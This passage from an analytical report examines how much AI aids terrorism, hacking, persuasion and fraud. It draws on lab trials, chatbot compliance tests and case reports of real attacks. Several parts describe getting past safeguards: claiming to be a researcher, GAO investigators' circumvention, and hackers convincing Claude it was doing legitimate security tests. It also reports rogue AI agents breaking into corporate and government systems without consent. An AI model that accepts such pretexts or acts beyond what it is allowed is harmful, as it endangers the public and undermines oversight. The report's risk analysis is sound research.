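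Hadley argues persuasively that terrorists will use such models, but his reply doesn't show that the models will let them carry out new kinds of attack. The largest models also need machines that few individuals own, though Hadley expects that someone could rent out access from a country with lax rules. He makes a stronger point about people who radicalise themselves alone. In an established group, other members can take a person's plan seriously, answer his doubts and keep encouraging him. A model can fill the same role for a lonely person, even if it never supplies a technical secret.

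The cautious habits that Byman and Subrahmanian describe are also found mainly in groups that need to keep their supporters. The two writers make an exception for cults and nihilists who want mass death and have no such supporters to lose. Bostrom had these people in mind, so the history of ordinary terrorism provides little evidence about the worst attacks.

### Defences against three kinds of harm

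*Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* divides defensive measures into those that act before anyone uses a system harmfully, those that act when that use starts to cause harm, and those that help people recover afterwards. The measures below mostly belong to the second group, and each works whether or not the attacker used AI.

| Harm | Defence | What it stops | What it misses | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
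| Engineered disease | Companies that make DNA check each order for dangerous sequences, and check who is buying. | Someone who has instructions for making a pathogen but lacks the material. | Orders to companies that don't check. | DNA companies and, through higher prices, honest laboratories. Governments pay for enforcement. |
| Hacking | Software makers use AI to find flaws and issue fixes sooner, and users install them promptly. | Attacks through flaws that someone has already found and fixed. | Undiscovered flaws, and old equipment that nobody maintains. | Software makers, and every organisation that has to test and install the fixes. |
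| Fraud | Banks delay unusual payments and check the identity of people who open accounts. | A swindler who must collect the money before the victim has time to think. | Small payments that look normal, and victims who insist on paying. | Banks, and honest customers whose payments arrive late. |

A swindler might clone a young woman's voice and ask her grandparents for bail money. If their bank holds the payment for a day, they have time to ring her. The delay works however good the imitation is, so the bank doesn't have to keep up with improvements in voice cloning. But it has to choose which payments to hold, because holding too many would hurt customers with real emergencies.

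Kapoor and Narayanan count it as an advantage that resilience imposes no costs on AI companies. But if governments do nothing else, banks, hospitals and taxpayers will pay to protect themselves from the misuse of products that other people profit from. Some money has begun to come from the industry's side. Zaremba, in *Resilience in the age of AI*, writes that the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, was finalising more than $130 million in resilience grants. It plans to spend $25 billion on resilience and medical research combined in the coming years. For computer security, it intends to concentrate on organisations that can't afford good protection. Those organisations need help most, but this funding also lets a body tied to an AI developer decide which defences against AI get built. Narayanan and Kapoor have suggested taxing AI companies to support journalism and the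 arts, and a government could pay for defences in the same way.

Governments have been slow to act partly because resilience requires so many people to cooperate. Legislators must provide money, agencies must share information, and thousands of hospitals and schools must change how they work, whereas a president can restrict an AI company with one order. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the US government isn't known for organising this kind of cooperation well. Critics can fairly answer that relying on it to improve is no more realistic than a plan to restrict models. Jackson (2026) argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that governments have a selfish reason to try, because a country's gain from AI is only what remains after subtracting the losses from accidents, misuse and disruption.

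### When one failure is too many

A bank that stops 95% of frauds is doing well, because the remaining 5% don't destroy it. Stopping only 95% of attempts to engineer a pandemic could be disastrous. If ten groups made a serious attempt in a decade and defences stopped 95% of attempts, the expected number of successful attacks would be 0.5. If AI helped 200 groups to try, the expected number would be ten. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that whatever works against existing bioterrorism will also work against bioterrorism with AI. That may be true of each attempt, but defences would have to stop 99.75% of the 200 attempts to keep the expected number at 0.5.

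They answer that AI helps with only part of the work. An attacker also needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and governments can make these harder to get. Suppose a novice has a 10% chance of finding usable instructions, a 20% chance of getting the materials and a 10% chance of completing the laboratory work. The chance of succeeding at all three is 0.2%. If AI guarantees that the novice finds usable instructions, the chance rises to 2%. Screening that cuts the chance of getting materials from 20% to 2% brings it back to 0.2%. The argument is weaker if AI can also coach the novice through the laboratory work, as Amodei fears. If coaching raises the chance of completing that work to 50%, the overall chance rises to 1% despite the screening.

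Defences can also be slow to develop, and a new vaccine can take years. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that restriction wouldn't provide those years either. In 2026 they thought it could delay access by a few months at most, because open-weight models followed the best closed ones so closely. This is a good argument against relying on restriction, but a few months could still be worth having. They seem to agree, since they don't rule out precaution and think testing models before release could give defenders time to prepare.

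In biology, supporters of resilience want to do as much of the slow work as possible before an attack. Toner suggests a universal flu vaccine and drugs that work against many viruses, and Zaremba adds equipment that cleans indoor air. Protective masks and clean air work against a pathogen nobody has seen before. Governments would have to pay for these defences without knowing whether an attack would ever come, although the defences would also help against natural outbreaks.

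Toner doesn't promise that any of this will be enough. A buffer could be too short, or someone could find a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. If AI advances so fast that several new threats arrive within a few years, she doesn't "particularly like our chances". She still thinks using each buffer well is a better bet than trying to stop the spread for good. Her plan also relies on defenders knowing what the newest models can do, and they would have no buffer against a model that someone builds and uses in secret.

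## How much AI adds to violent attacks and hacking

All four views depend partly on how much AI helps someone who wants to do serious harm. Researchers have studied this by giving untrained people biology tasks with and without AI, asking chatbots to help with terrorism, and testing whether models can break into simulated networks. Police investigations and companies' reports of break-ins provide evidence of what attackers have already done, though it is usually much easier to show that an attacker used AI than that he needed it.

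### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Amodei fears that a model could guide an average person through months of laboratory work. Active Site, a non-profit that studies biological risks, ran the largest test of this idea so far, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The study recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks' experience of the relevant methods. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 had only the internet, and the organisers blocked AI tools on their devices.

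Participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from a known genetic sequence, though the virus they worked with was a harmless one used in gene therapy. The trial mainly measured how many participants completed the three central tasks, which were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. They had a goal, a fully equipped laboratory and a list of supplies that included some they didn't need, but no instructions. They could try as often as they liked. The staff who assessed the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

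Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). A difference that small could easily be chance. Forecasters had expected AI to help much more. Before the results came out, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 47 experts in biosecurity and virology and 30 superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting events) for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. Hong and colleagues report that the forecast was 27% with AI and 12% without.

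The AI group did better on less demanding measures. In that group, 68.8% grew cells successfully, compared with 55.3% of the others, and they did so about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues also divided the last four tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. Their best estimate from all the tasks together is that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the uncertainty is wide, ranging from about a quarter less likely to 2.6 times as likely.

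The trial could easily have missed a worrying effect because so few people finished. Suppose AI raises a novice's chance of success at each of three tasks from 40% to 50% (invented figures). The chance of succeeding at all three rises from 6.4% to 12.5%, so in a trial of this size about ten people would finish with AI and five without. Doubling the number of people who can make a virus would matter a great deal, but Hong and colleagues calculate that their trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect of roughly that size. The result is good evidence against a tenfold increase but only weak evidence against a doubling.

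The trial was also easier than a real attack in some ways. Participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they did separate tasks instead of one project from start to finish. The companies' safety filters were off, so the models may have been more helpful than the public versions. But a determined attacker could spend much longer than eight weeks. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, helped fund the trial. The researchers registered their main measure in advance and analysed the data without knowing who had used AI, which left little room for a funder's interests to affect the results.

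### Why AI helped much more at a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a far larger effect, in a study without any laboratory work. It tested 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments. Ten from fields such as English and philosophy answered written questions over two months, alternating between using AI and using only the internet. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program. Most of them did one long computer task, either with AI or without it. Participants had up to 13 hours for the most demanding tasks.

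Zhang and colleagues write that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate than novices without it. This figure is a ratio of odds, where odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. Accuracy itself was about 5% without AI and just over 17% with it, or roughly three and a half times as high. On a test of practical virology problems, novices with AI scored 27.7%, compared with 22.2% for experts who had only the internet.

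| Study | Measure | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | Completed the three central laboratory tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Hong and colleagues | Grew cells successfully | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Accuracy across all computer tasks | over 17% | about 5% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Score on practical virology problems | 27.7% | 5.1% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Score on a virology design task, with the key paper supplied | 53.4% | 58.2% |

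The gap exists mainly because a novice can copy a model's answer to a written question without understanding it, so a study like this partly measures how much the models know. Models working alone often did better than the people using them. On one molecular biology test, a model scored 49.2% by itself, while novices with AI scored 25.3%.

Nobody can copy a manual skill in the same way. Both groups in the laboratory trial said YouTube had helped them more than any single model, probably because handling cells is easier to learn by watching someone do it. The models often recommended the wrong DNA sequences and supplies, and beginners struggled to get accurate answers from them. Two in five people in the AI group never uploaded a photograph to a model.

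For the task in the last row of the table, Zhang and colleagues gave every participant the scientific paper they needed, and the advantage of having AI disappeared. They think this is because participants no longer had to search for the right paper, which suggests that AI had been helping with the search. A mistake in the instructions and some refusals by the models also affected the result. This result fits the laboratory trial, in which AI helped people get started and choose an approach more than it helped them finish.

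Both studies support Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that an attacker needs materials and practical skill as well as instructions. But the computer study shows that AI can already make specialist knowledge much easier to find and apply. That study has weaknesses, since only ten people answered all the written questions and everyone knew whether they had AI, but the effect was large and appeared on seven of the eight sets of tasks.

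### What 2025 models can tell us about 2026 models

Both studies mainly used models from the first half of 2025, such as OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Companies have since replaced these with much more capable models. A researcher who co-wrote the laboratory trial notes in an article for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, that in-depth studies often don't fit companies' product release schedules. The trial ended in August 2025, and its results appeared in February 2026.

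Some of the obstacles that participants faced should shrink as models improve. Better models will recommend fewer wrong sequences, and people will get better at asking them for help. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026), a review of AI in biology, finds that AI's progress in writing code has made specialist biology software easier to use than it was in mid-2025. Other obstacles depend less on the model, such as the risk of contaminating a dish of cells with an unsteady hand. The 2025 results are therefore a reasonable guide to how hard laboratory work is for beginners, but a poor guide to the most that a late-2026 model could add. Hong and colleagues warn against using them to estimate the worst case.

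People with training may gain more than novices, because they already have the practical skills and can spot a model's mistakes. Anthropic reported a 2026 test with 33 PhD-level biologists, in which those with AI scored 0.64 out of 1 and those with only the internet scored 0.37. Assessors judged none of the plans fully workable. This was again a test on paper, and there seems to be no published trial of how much AI helps experts in the laboratory.

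Active Site planned another study of novices for 2026. It expects the study to produce chat logs, laboratory notes and measures of progress on each task, according to *Active Site*, a notice from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. Active Site does not appear to have published results by early December 2026. If about 5% of people with the newer models complete a similar set of tasks, Amodei's fear about novices will look premature. If 20% or 30% do, and the group without AI does no better than before, the case for restricting AI help with biology will be much stronger.

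### What chatbots tell people who ask about attacks

Most terrorists use guns and bombs, so the biology trials cover only a small part of the problem. In 2026 Tech Against Terrorism, which Adam Hadley runs, tested how models respond to requests for help with terrorism more generally. Its staff graded nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models, 23 of them open-weight. They made each request once, with no follow-up, and gave a harmful purpose, a research purpose or no particular purpose.

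Models complied with 17% of requests when the user said they wanted to cause harm, and with 42% when the user claimed to be a researcher. Because the technical content was the same, this is good evidence that the stated purpose caused the difference. Anyone can claim to be a researcher, so a safeguard that depends on the user's honesty gives little protection.

The testers also tried to measure uplift by running equivalent web searches and collecting what a competent person might have found in a similar time. About a third of the models' responses gave real help beyond this. The models refused 57% of requests outright, and another 15% of responses gave a warning followed by the full answer. They refused requests about explosives most often, about 80% of the time. They complied with about two-thirds of requests for help with avoiding detection or with planning and automating an operation.

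Hadley regards all these figures as lower bounds, because a real user who met a refusal would rephrase the question. They are lower bounds on how often a persistent person could get an answer, but not on harm, because a single-question test doesn't measure whether that person could then carry out an attack. The 42% average is also not the chance that a popular chatbot would help, because it weights a little-used model the same as one with a billion users. The pilot covered only 26 of the 152 kinds of misuse on Tech Against Terrorism's list. In October 2026, CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* reported that three in five models had failed the organisation's test.

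In spring 2026 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal policy for Congress, covertly tested the four most used AI services, ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, its staff asked two of them, chosen at random, for a plan for a mass-casualty bombing and the other two for a plan for attacking the electricity grid. Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026) reports that the investigators got round the safeguards and obtained what GAO considered a feasible plan from each service in under 12 hours.

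This is strong evidence that the safeguards on major closed models could fail in early 2026. It is weaker evidence of uplift, because a capable investigator might have produced a feasible plan from maps and public documents. An attacker would also have to obtain the weapons and avoid being caught. Still, GAO's results and the pilot both support the recommendation of an opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) that AI companies treat conventional attacks about as seriously as chemical, biological and nuclear ones.

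### AI in real plots and attacks

By July 2026 Tech Against Terrorism had recorded more than 30 plots or attacks in which someone used AI for practical help. They involved at least 11 AI tools and were linked to more than 70 deaths. The true number of plots and attacks is probably higher. Hadley points out that arrests and prosecutions reflect what people did months or years earlier, and that many cases never lead to a charge. The police may also never recover a conversation with a model that someone ran on a private computer.

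AI probably caused fewer than 70 deaths in the cases on the list, since some of the attackers would have killed people without it. The total across all cases could still be higher than 70, because the list is incomplete. Cases can also become public before anyone knows what AI contributed. Police in Montreal arrested a teenager suspected of planning a school attack and said he had allegedly used AI in the planning, but they had not yet released the details, according to ICCT's *"Tell me how to make a bomb"*.

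On 17 May 2025 Guy Edward Bartkus, who objected to people being born without their consent, set off a car bomb outside a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killing himself and injuring four others. He wanted to impose a belief that almost nobody shared, which is an extreme example of a narrow ideological goal.

According to the FBI's criminal complaint against Daniel Park, an alleged accomplice, records from an AI chat application showed that Bartkus had looked up information about making explosives. The complaint also alleges that Park held similar beliefs, sent Bartkus a large quantity of a chemical used in explosives, and spent about two weeks at his house, where the two men experimented together. Park died in custody in June 2025, so no court tested these claims.

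The records are good evidence that Bartkus consulted AI, but nothing made public shows that he needed it. People had built similar bombs long before chatbots existed, and books and websites already described them. Park allegedly provided the materials and physical help, which a chatbot could not. AI may have saved Bartkus some time or corrected a mistake. To show that it changed the outcome, investigators would need to find a problem that he solved with the model's help and probably could not have solved otherwise.

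The deadly explosion near the Red Fort in Delhi in November 2025 raises the same difficulty. *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (McElroy, 2026) reports Tech Against Terrorism's finding that a cell aligned with al-Qaeda had used ChatGPT to research bomb-making. According to Byman and Subrahmanian, one suspect had researched a rocket, which is not what exploded. If their account is complete, AI may have contributed nothing to the weapon that killed people.

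Antonia Juelich, a researcher at Cambridge, interviewed former members of the Nigerian jihadist group Boko Haram in 2025 and early 2026. They told her that the group had started using AI years earlier. *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026) describes AI as part of the group's fighting and daily operations. Former members may exaggerate or misremember, and interviews can't show how many attacks would have failed without AI. But their accounts count against the view, in Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin's *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats* (2026), that many of the expected threats are still hypothetical. They fit better with CSIS's prediction that the effect on terrorism will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary".

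### Skilled and unskilled hackers

AI can do much more of a hacker's work than a bomber's, because nearly all hacking happens on a computer and doesn't require a laboratory or a supplier. A model can also try something, check whether it worked and try again. This can help skilled groups work faster, or let unskilled people do things they couldn't do before.

In September 2025 Anthropic detected a skilled group using its programming tool, Claude Code, to try to spy on about 30 organisations. In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the company says it is highly confident that the Chinese state sponsored the group. The hackers persuaded Claude that it was helping a security firm with legitimate tests. Anthropic estimates that AI did 80–90% of the work, with people stepping in for a few important decisions. The group succeeded against a small number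 of its targets.

These hackers could presumably have broken into some of the same organisations without AI, but they would have needed more people or more time. They also had to check Claude's results, which sometimes included passwords that didn't work or public information presented as secret. The company that makes Claude estimated AI's share of the work, not how much more the group achieved with it. A group that leaves 90% of its work to a model might be only twice as successful.

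A campaign in early 2026 is a better example of AI helping people with little skill. Amazon's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) describes a Russian-speaking attacker, either one person or a small group, who wanted money and had limited technical ability. Between 11 January and 18 February, the attacker used commercial AI services to help get into more than 600 firewalls, which are devices meant to keep intruders out of a network, in over 55 countries.

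The attacker got in through weak passwords and badly configured devices, without discovering any new flaw. When a network was properly protected, the attacker usually gave up and tried another. Amazon judged that a campaign this large would previously have taken a bigger and more skilled team. AI helped the attacker reach many more organisations with poor defences, but not defeat strong ones. This supports spending on ordinary security, because stronger passwords and a second login check would have stopped many of the break-ins.

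### A simulated company network

In both of those campaigns, hackers used models much weaker than the best ones available in December 2026. On 1 December the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published results from its hardest cyber range in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). A cyber range is a simulated network for practising attacks. AISI had secured this one and not deliberately left a way in. Both OpenAI models took it over without human help in every run they completed, and they carried out original security research to do it. The median cost with GPT-6.2 Astra was $168.

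Progress had been very fast. No model had taken over AISI's smaller, weakly defended test network until April, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded on the harder network. AISI thinks the new result supports OpenAI's decision to give both Astra models its "Critical" rating for cyber risk.

The test was easier than a real attack in three ways. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards, so the result doesn't show what an ordinary ChatGPT user could do. Nobody was defending the network, whereas a large company might notice an intruder and cut off access. And a setup mistake gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended. The result suggests that these models can find and combine weaknesses in a well-secured network when nobody is watching it, and many real networks go unwatched at night or over a holiday.

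Some evidence comes from real break-ins rather than simulations. *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (Pazzanese, 2026) reports that AI agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google broke into hundreds of corporate and government systems in the United States and Australia during 2026. The agents were rogue rather than directed by criminals, but the systems' owners had not agreed to a test.

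The AISI result also makes the distinction between skilled and unskilled hackers matter less. The Russian-speaking attacker had to manage AI tools for weeks and still failed against good defences. If a model can take over a network unaided, its user only has to choose a target and tell it to start. For someone with a narrow goal, such as an activist who wants to shut down a clinic or a trader who wants to read a rival's email, the main obstacle would then be getting the model without its safeguards.

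### Predictions about the first major attack

On 15 October 2026, Stephen Casper and several co-authors published *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* through Harvard's Belfer Center. The paper starts from the premise that such an attack has already happened and examines which mistakes by developers, distributors and governments might have led to it. It makes nine falsifiable predictions about the first major terrorist attack to involve AI and a cyber, biological or chemical weapon.

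Casper explained some of the reasoning to Pazzanese. He counts an event as major if it causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, thresholds similar to those in some AI laws. He expects biological, chemical and cyber attacks to be the main dangers, and he thinks the attackers will probably use either an open-weight model or a poorly safeguarded closed frontier model. The hypothetical cases below show what would support or contradict these two expectations.

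| First major attack | Kind of attack | Kind of model |
|---|---|---|
| Extremists use an open-weight model to disable hospital computers, causing $2 billion in damage. | Supports | Supports |
| A man plans a conventional bombing with a poorly safeguarded closed frontier model and kills 60 people. | Contradicts | Supports |
| A cult steals the weights of a closed model and uses it to prepare a chemical attack that injures 200 people. | Supports | Contradicts |
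| Extremists defeat safeguards that independent testers had rated as strong, and release a pathogen that kills 100 people. | Supports | Contradicts |

The expectation about models is a safer prediction than it sounds, because open-weight models and poorly safeguarded closed ones make up most of what an attacker could use. It would mean very little if people judged safeguards poor only because an attack had succeeded, so independent testers would need to rate the safeguards beforehand, as Tech Against Terrorism and GAO have begun to do.

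Investigators would also have to agree on what makes an attack "AI-enabled". If one conversation with a chatbot were enough, the Palm Springs attack would qualify except for its size, and investigators might learn little from the first major case about what AI adds. If they had to show that the attackers could not have succeeded without AI, they might never settle the question. A workable test would be whether AI did a necessary part of the work that nobody in the group had the skill to do. Police could often judge that from chat logs and from what the attackers had managed to do before they started using a model.

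Several years without a major attack would not refute Casper's two expectations, because they are about how such an attack would happen. There might have been no attack because defences were working, because few people wanted to carry one out, or because AI still added too little to make one possible.

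## How much AI adds to persuasion, fraud and pressure on public bodies

Most people who misuse AI want to change what other people believe, take their money or get a decision out of a public body, rather than plan a bombing or break into a company's network. A single attempt at persuasion, fraud or pressure rarely does much damage, so the harm depends largely on how many attempts people can make.

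### What people misuse AI for

Marchal, Xu and colleagues (2024), at Google DeepMind and two other parts of Google, collected 191 cases of generative AI misuse reported between January 2023 and March 2024 for their paper *Generative AI Misuse*. They tried to count the motives by judging from the reports what each person seemed to want.

| Goal | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sway opinion | 27% | Consultants to a Philadelphia sheriff invented favourable news stories for her campaign website. |
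| Make money from a product or service | 21% | People filled online shops with machine-written books, or sold fake sexual images of celebrities. |
| Commit fraud | 18% | Swindlers posed as an employee's colleagues on a video call and obtained $25 million. |
| Research or test a model's weaknesses | 15% | Researchers tricked chatbots into ignoring their instructions. |
| Harass someone | 6% | Pupils shared fake nude images of their classmates. |
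| Spread a message more widely | 4% | Campaigners recreated the voices of people killed in school shootings to call for gun control. |

Terrorism and cyberattacks together made up less than 3%. A case that used two tactics counts twice in these percentages. Most people involved needed very little technical skill, and some broke neither the law nor the AI company's rules. Marchal and colleagues worried about these cases too, because a politician who quietly uses AI to improve his image can mislead voters without doing anything a filter would catch.

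AI companies have since published more detailed evidence from their own records. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company shut down between December 2025 and August 2026, including nine influence campaigns and a network of deceptive dating apps. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) also includes case studies of romance scams and covert influence.

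In the 2024 cases, people mostly used AI to fake a voice, a face or a picture. By 2026 some were also using it for office work. A Russian-speaking man who ran propaganda through a radio station in the Central African Republic used Claude to write employment contracts that required loyalty to the country's president. He also used it to score his journalists' articles and recommend whom to dismiss.

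Neither news reports nor the cases AI companies publish show how common each motive is. Journalists report striking cases, and a covert campaign that works may never reach the news. An AI company sees only its own customers, catches only some of those who misuse its models, and chooses which cases to publish. Anthropic says its cases "aren't typical misuse". Companies also can't see what people do with open-weight models on their own machines. The 27% and 18% are therefore a reasonable guide to what reporters noticed in 2023, but they don't show the proportions in 2026.

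### What a nine-minute conversation can change

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) reports the largest experiments on political persuasion, run by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and several universities. They recruited 76,977 British adults to each talk to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues, and told the model which way to shift the participant's view. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The researchers compared the results with those of people who had no persuasive conversation.

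Conversations lasted nine minutes on average and moved people by about 9 points. The most persuasive standard model, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, moved them by nearly 12. When the researchers contacted some participants again a month later, 36% to 42% of the original effect remained.

They also tested what makes a model more persuasive:

| Change | Extra points of persuasion |
|---|---|
| A conversation instead of a 200-word message | 2.9 to 3.6 |
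| The March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.5 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence, instead of just to be persuasive | 2.3 |
| Choosing the most promising of at least 12 draft replies (open models) | 2.3 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| Giving the model personal information about the user | 0.4 |

In these experiments, AI persuaded people mostly by giving them a lot of information. When the researchers told the March 2025 GPT-4o to use evidence, it made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than ten under other instructions. The last row is surprising because people have long feared that AI would work out each voter's weaknesses and exploit them.

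Many of those claims were wrong. Across all the experiments 81% were broadly accurate, but the March 2025 GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 78% to 62% when the researchers told it to use evidence. Inaccuracy seems to be a side effect of making so many claims, not the reason they persuade. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it became slightly less accurate and no more persuasive. A listener can't check 25 claims in nine minutes, and a campaigner who only wants to win has little reason to care if some are false.

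The most important result for the debate about open-weight models concerns Llama 3.1 8B, which is small enough to run on a laptop. On its own, it shifted people's views by about 6 points. When the researchers added a second model to pick the best of its draft replies, the effect rose to about 9 points, matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that people with little computing power could build very persuasive systems and avoid the safeguards on closed models. However, the model that picked the replies was a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had trained on more than 56,000 earlier conversations. Someone copying the method would need similar data and a good model to pick the replies. Open-weight models have since improved enough that a suitable model is unlikely to be hard to find.

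### Moving 10,000 opinions

An average shift of 9.4 points on a 100-point scale could come from everybody moving a little, rather than from 9.4% of people changing sides. But if we treat the two as equivalent to get a rough estimate of what a campaign would need, changing 10,000 minds would take about 106,000 conversations. If only 40% of the effect lasts a month, changing 10,000 minds for that long would take about 266,000.

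Paying to run a chatbot for political persuasion is easier than getting people to talk to it. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) puts the computing cost at about five cents per conversation, or some $13,000 for about 260,000 conversations. Those conversations would also take 40,000 hours of people's time, and most people don't want to spend nine minutes arguing about politics with a chatbot.

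Chen and colleagues tested how hard it is to get people to talk to a chatbot by buying advertisements on Meta's social networks that offered $1 to anyone who did. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement, 73 said at least two things to the chatbot. At that rate, a campaign would have to show its advertisement to 30 million people to get 266,000 conversations. The advertisements and payments would cost about $960,000, more than 70 times the cost of the computing.

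Chen and colleagues estimated that winning a vote costs a political campaign between $48 and $74 with a chatbot and about $100 with video advertisements. This comparison favors chatbots because it assumes that they would persuade people in real life as well as they did in the survey, but that advertisements would have only 1% of their survey effect. Of the 12 experts consulted, the lowest guess was 1% and the median was 14%, which would lower the cost of a vote won by advertising to about $7. Newer models have since persuaded people more than campaign advertisements did in survey experiments, but they can't persuade voters who don't stay to hear the argument.

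A company that owns a popular chatbot doesn't have to pay for an audience, and xAI's changes to Grok showed that an owner may try to use the one it has. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested how much this could achieve. They built a chatbot service and had 3,160 American voters use it for four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The other participants had an ordinary chatbot. At the end, some of them had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

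| Treatment | Change in support for a basic income of $1,500 a month |
|---|---|
| Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | 1 percentage point |
| One openly persuasive conversation | 21 percentage points |

The hidden campaign failed mainly because basic income rarely came up. After five weeks, only a third of the group had seen any mention of it, although the researchers had chosen a topic that fits easily into conversations about jobs and money. Even after they added economic news and suggested questions to everyone's home page, 40% of the group never saw it mentioned.

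Velez and colleagues conclude that a company could have much effect only by persuading people openly, which customers and regulators could notice. Their experiment is the best evidence so far about persuasion in ordinary use, because people brought their own questions to the chatbot, although the researchers paid them to use it. But a shift of one percentage point among 100 million voters would be a million people, enough to decide a close election. The experiment was too small to settle whether an effect of that size is real, since the plausible range ran from 1.6 points away from the intended view to 3.7 points towards it. People also hold their opinions about basic income less firmly than their choice of party, so the effect on an election would probably be smaller.

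### Seventy newspapers without readers

Someone who doesn't own a chatbot can still use AI to fill websites and social networks with articles and comments. In its report, Anthropic traced one such operation to LKM Company, a French advertising agency that appeared to take whichever side its clients paid for.

In mid-2025 the agency registered about 70 websites within ten weeks and made them look like independent local newspapers. It used Claude in two ways:

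- Claude wrote original articles in a fixed format, with a set length and links to other articles on the site, so that software could publish them automatically and search engines would rank them higher.
- Claude rewrote real journalists' reports with a political slant. Sometimes it turned the same report into two articles with opposite slants for different audiences.

The agency published the articles under the names of reporters who didn't exist. Each newspaper had an account on X, and more than 250 other fake accounts commented on the posts. By the time Anthropic banned the agency, the sites had published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. One group of 318 articles mostly supported the government of the Democratic Republic of Congo in its dispute with Rwanda. On 11 September 2025, several sites published nearly identical articles about that conflict within three minutes of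 each other, which helped expose them.

AI clearly increased how much the agency could produce, since hiring writers for almost 9,000 articles in 20 languages would have been very expensive. It did much less to increase readership. Anthropic found little sign that real people had responded to most of the articles, and no sign that the articles had spread beyond the agency's own sites and accounts. Nobody has shown that they changed anyone's opinion. Anthropic rated the operation 2 on the Breakout Scale, which researchers use to grade influence campaigns from 1 (confined to one community on one platform) to 6.

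Anthropic says it stopped the operation before it could build an audience. That may be part of the explanation, but the sites had been publishing since at least September 2025 and Anthropic's report only covers bans from December onwards, so the agency had months to find readers. But Anthropic can't see who reads a website, and some people may have found the articles through a search engine and left no comment.

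Other recent campaigns did no better. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes operators, probably in China, who used ChatGPT to write comments and draw cartoons blaming data centres for high electricity bills. Most of their posts got little or no response. The complaint was already popular with real Americans, independently of the fake accounts.

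The campaigns in Anthropic's report that reached the most real people relied on established broadcasters. Russian state media used Claude to help write and translate stories, which then went out on radio, television and channels that already had followers. Extra articles gain a lone activist very little if nobody reads them, so a government or rich media owner that already has an audience can gain more from AI-written propaganda.

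### Why cheaper messages make more people worth swindling

A swindler doesn't need a large audience, because one victim who pays can cover the cost of hundreds who don't. The expected profit from each attempt is:

profit = chance of success × takings − cost of the attempt

Suppose a romance swindler has a list of 10,000 people and takes $2,000 from anyone who falls for the scam. Of the people on the list, 500 are lonely and trusting, and 4% of them would pay. Only 0.1% of the other 9,500 would. Hiring someone to chat with one person for a few weeks costs $40, while using AI costs 50 cents. All the figures are invented.

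| | 500 likely victims | 9,500 unlikely victims |
|---|---|---|
| Expected takings per person | $80 | $2 |
| Profit per person with a hired writer | $40 | −$38 |
| Profit per person with AI | $79.50 | $1.50 |

With hired writers, the swindler contacts only the 500 likely victims, cheats 20 of them and makes $20,000. With AI, it is profitable to contact everyone, so he cheats about 30 people and makes $54,000. Most of the extra profit comes from saving on wages, but the ten or so extra victims are people he would not otherwise have contacted.

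This assumes that AI is as convincing as the hired writer. If it were only half as convincing, the swindler would cheat about 15 people instead of 20 but still make $24,500. He would be better off switching to AI even though fewer people lost money. So evidence that swindlers are taking up AI does not by itself show that they are cheating more people.

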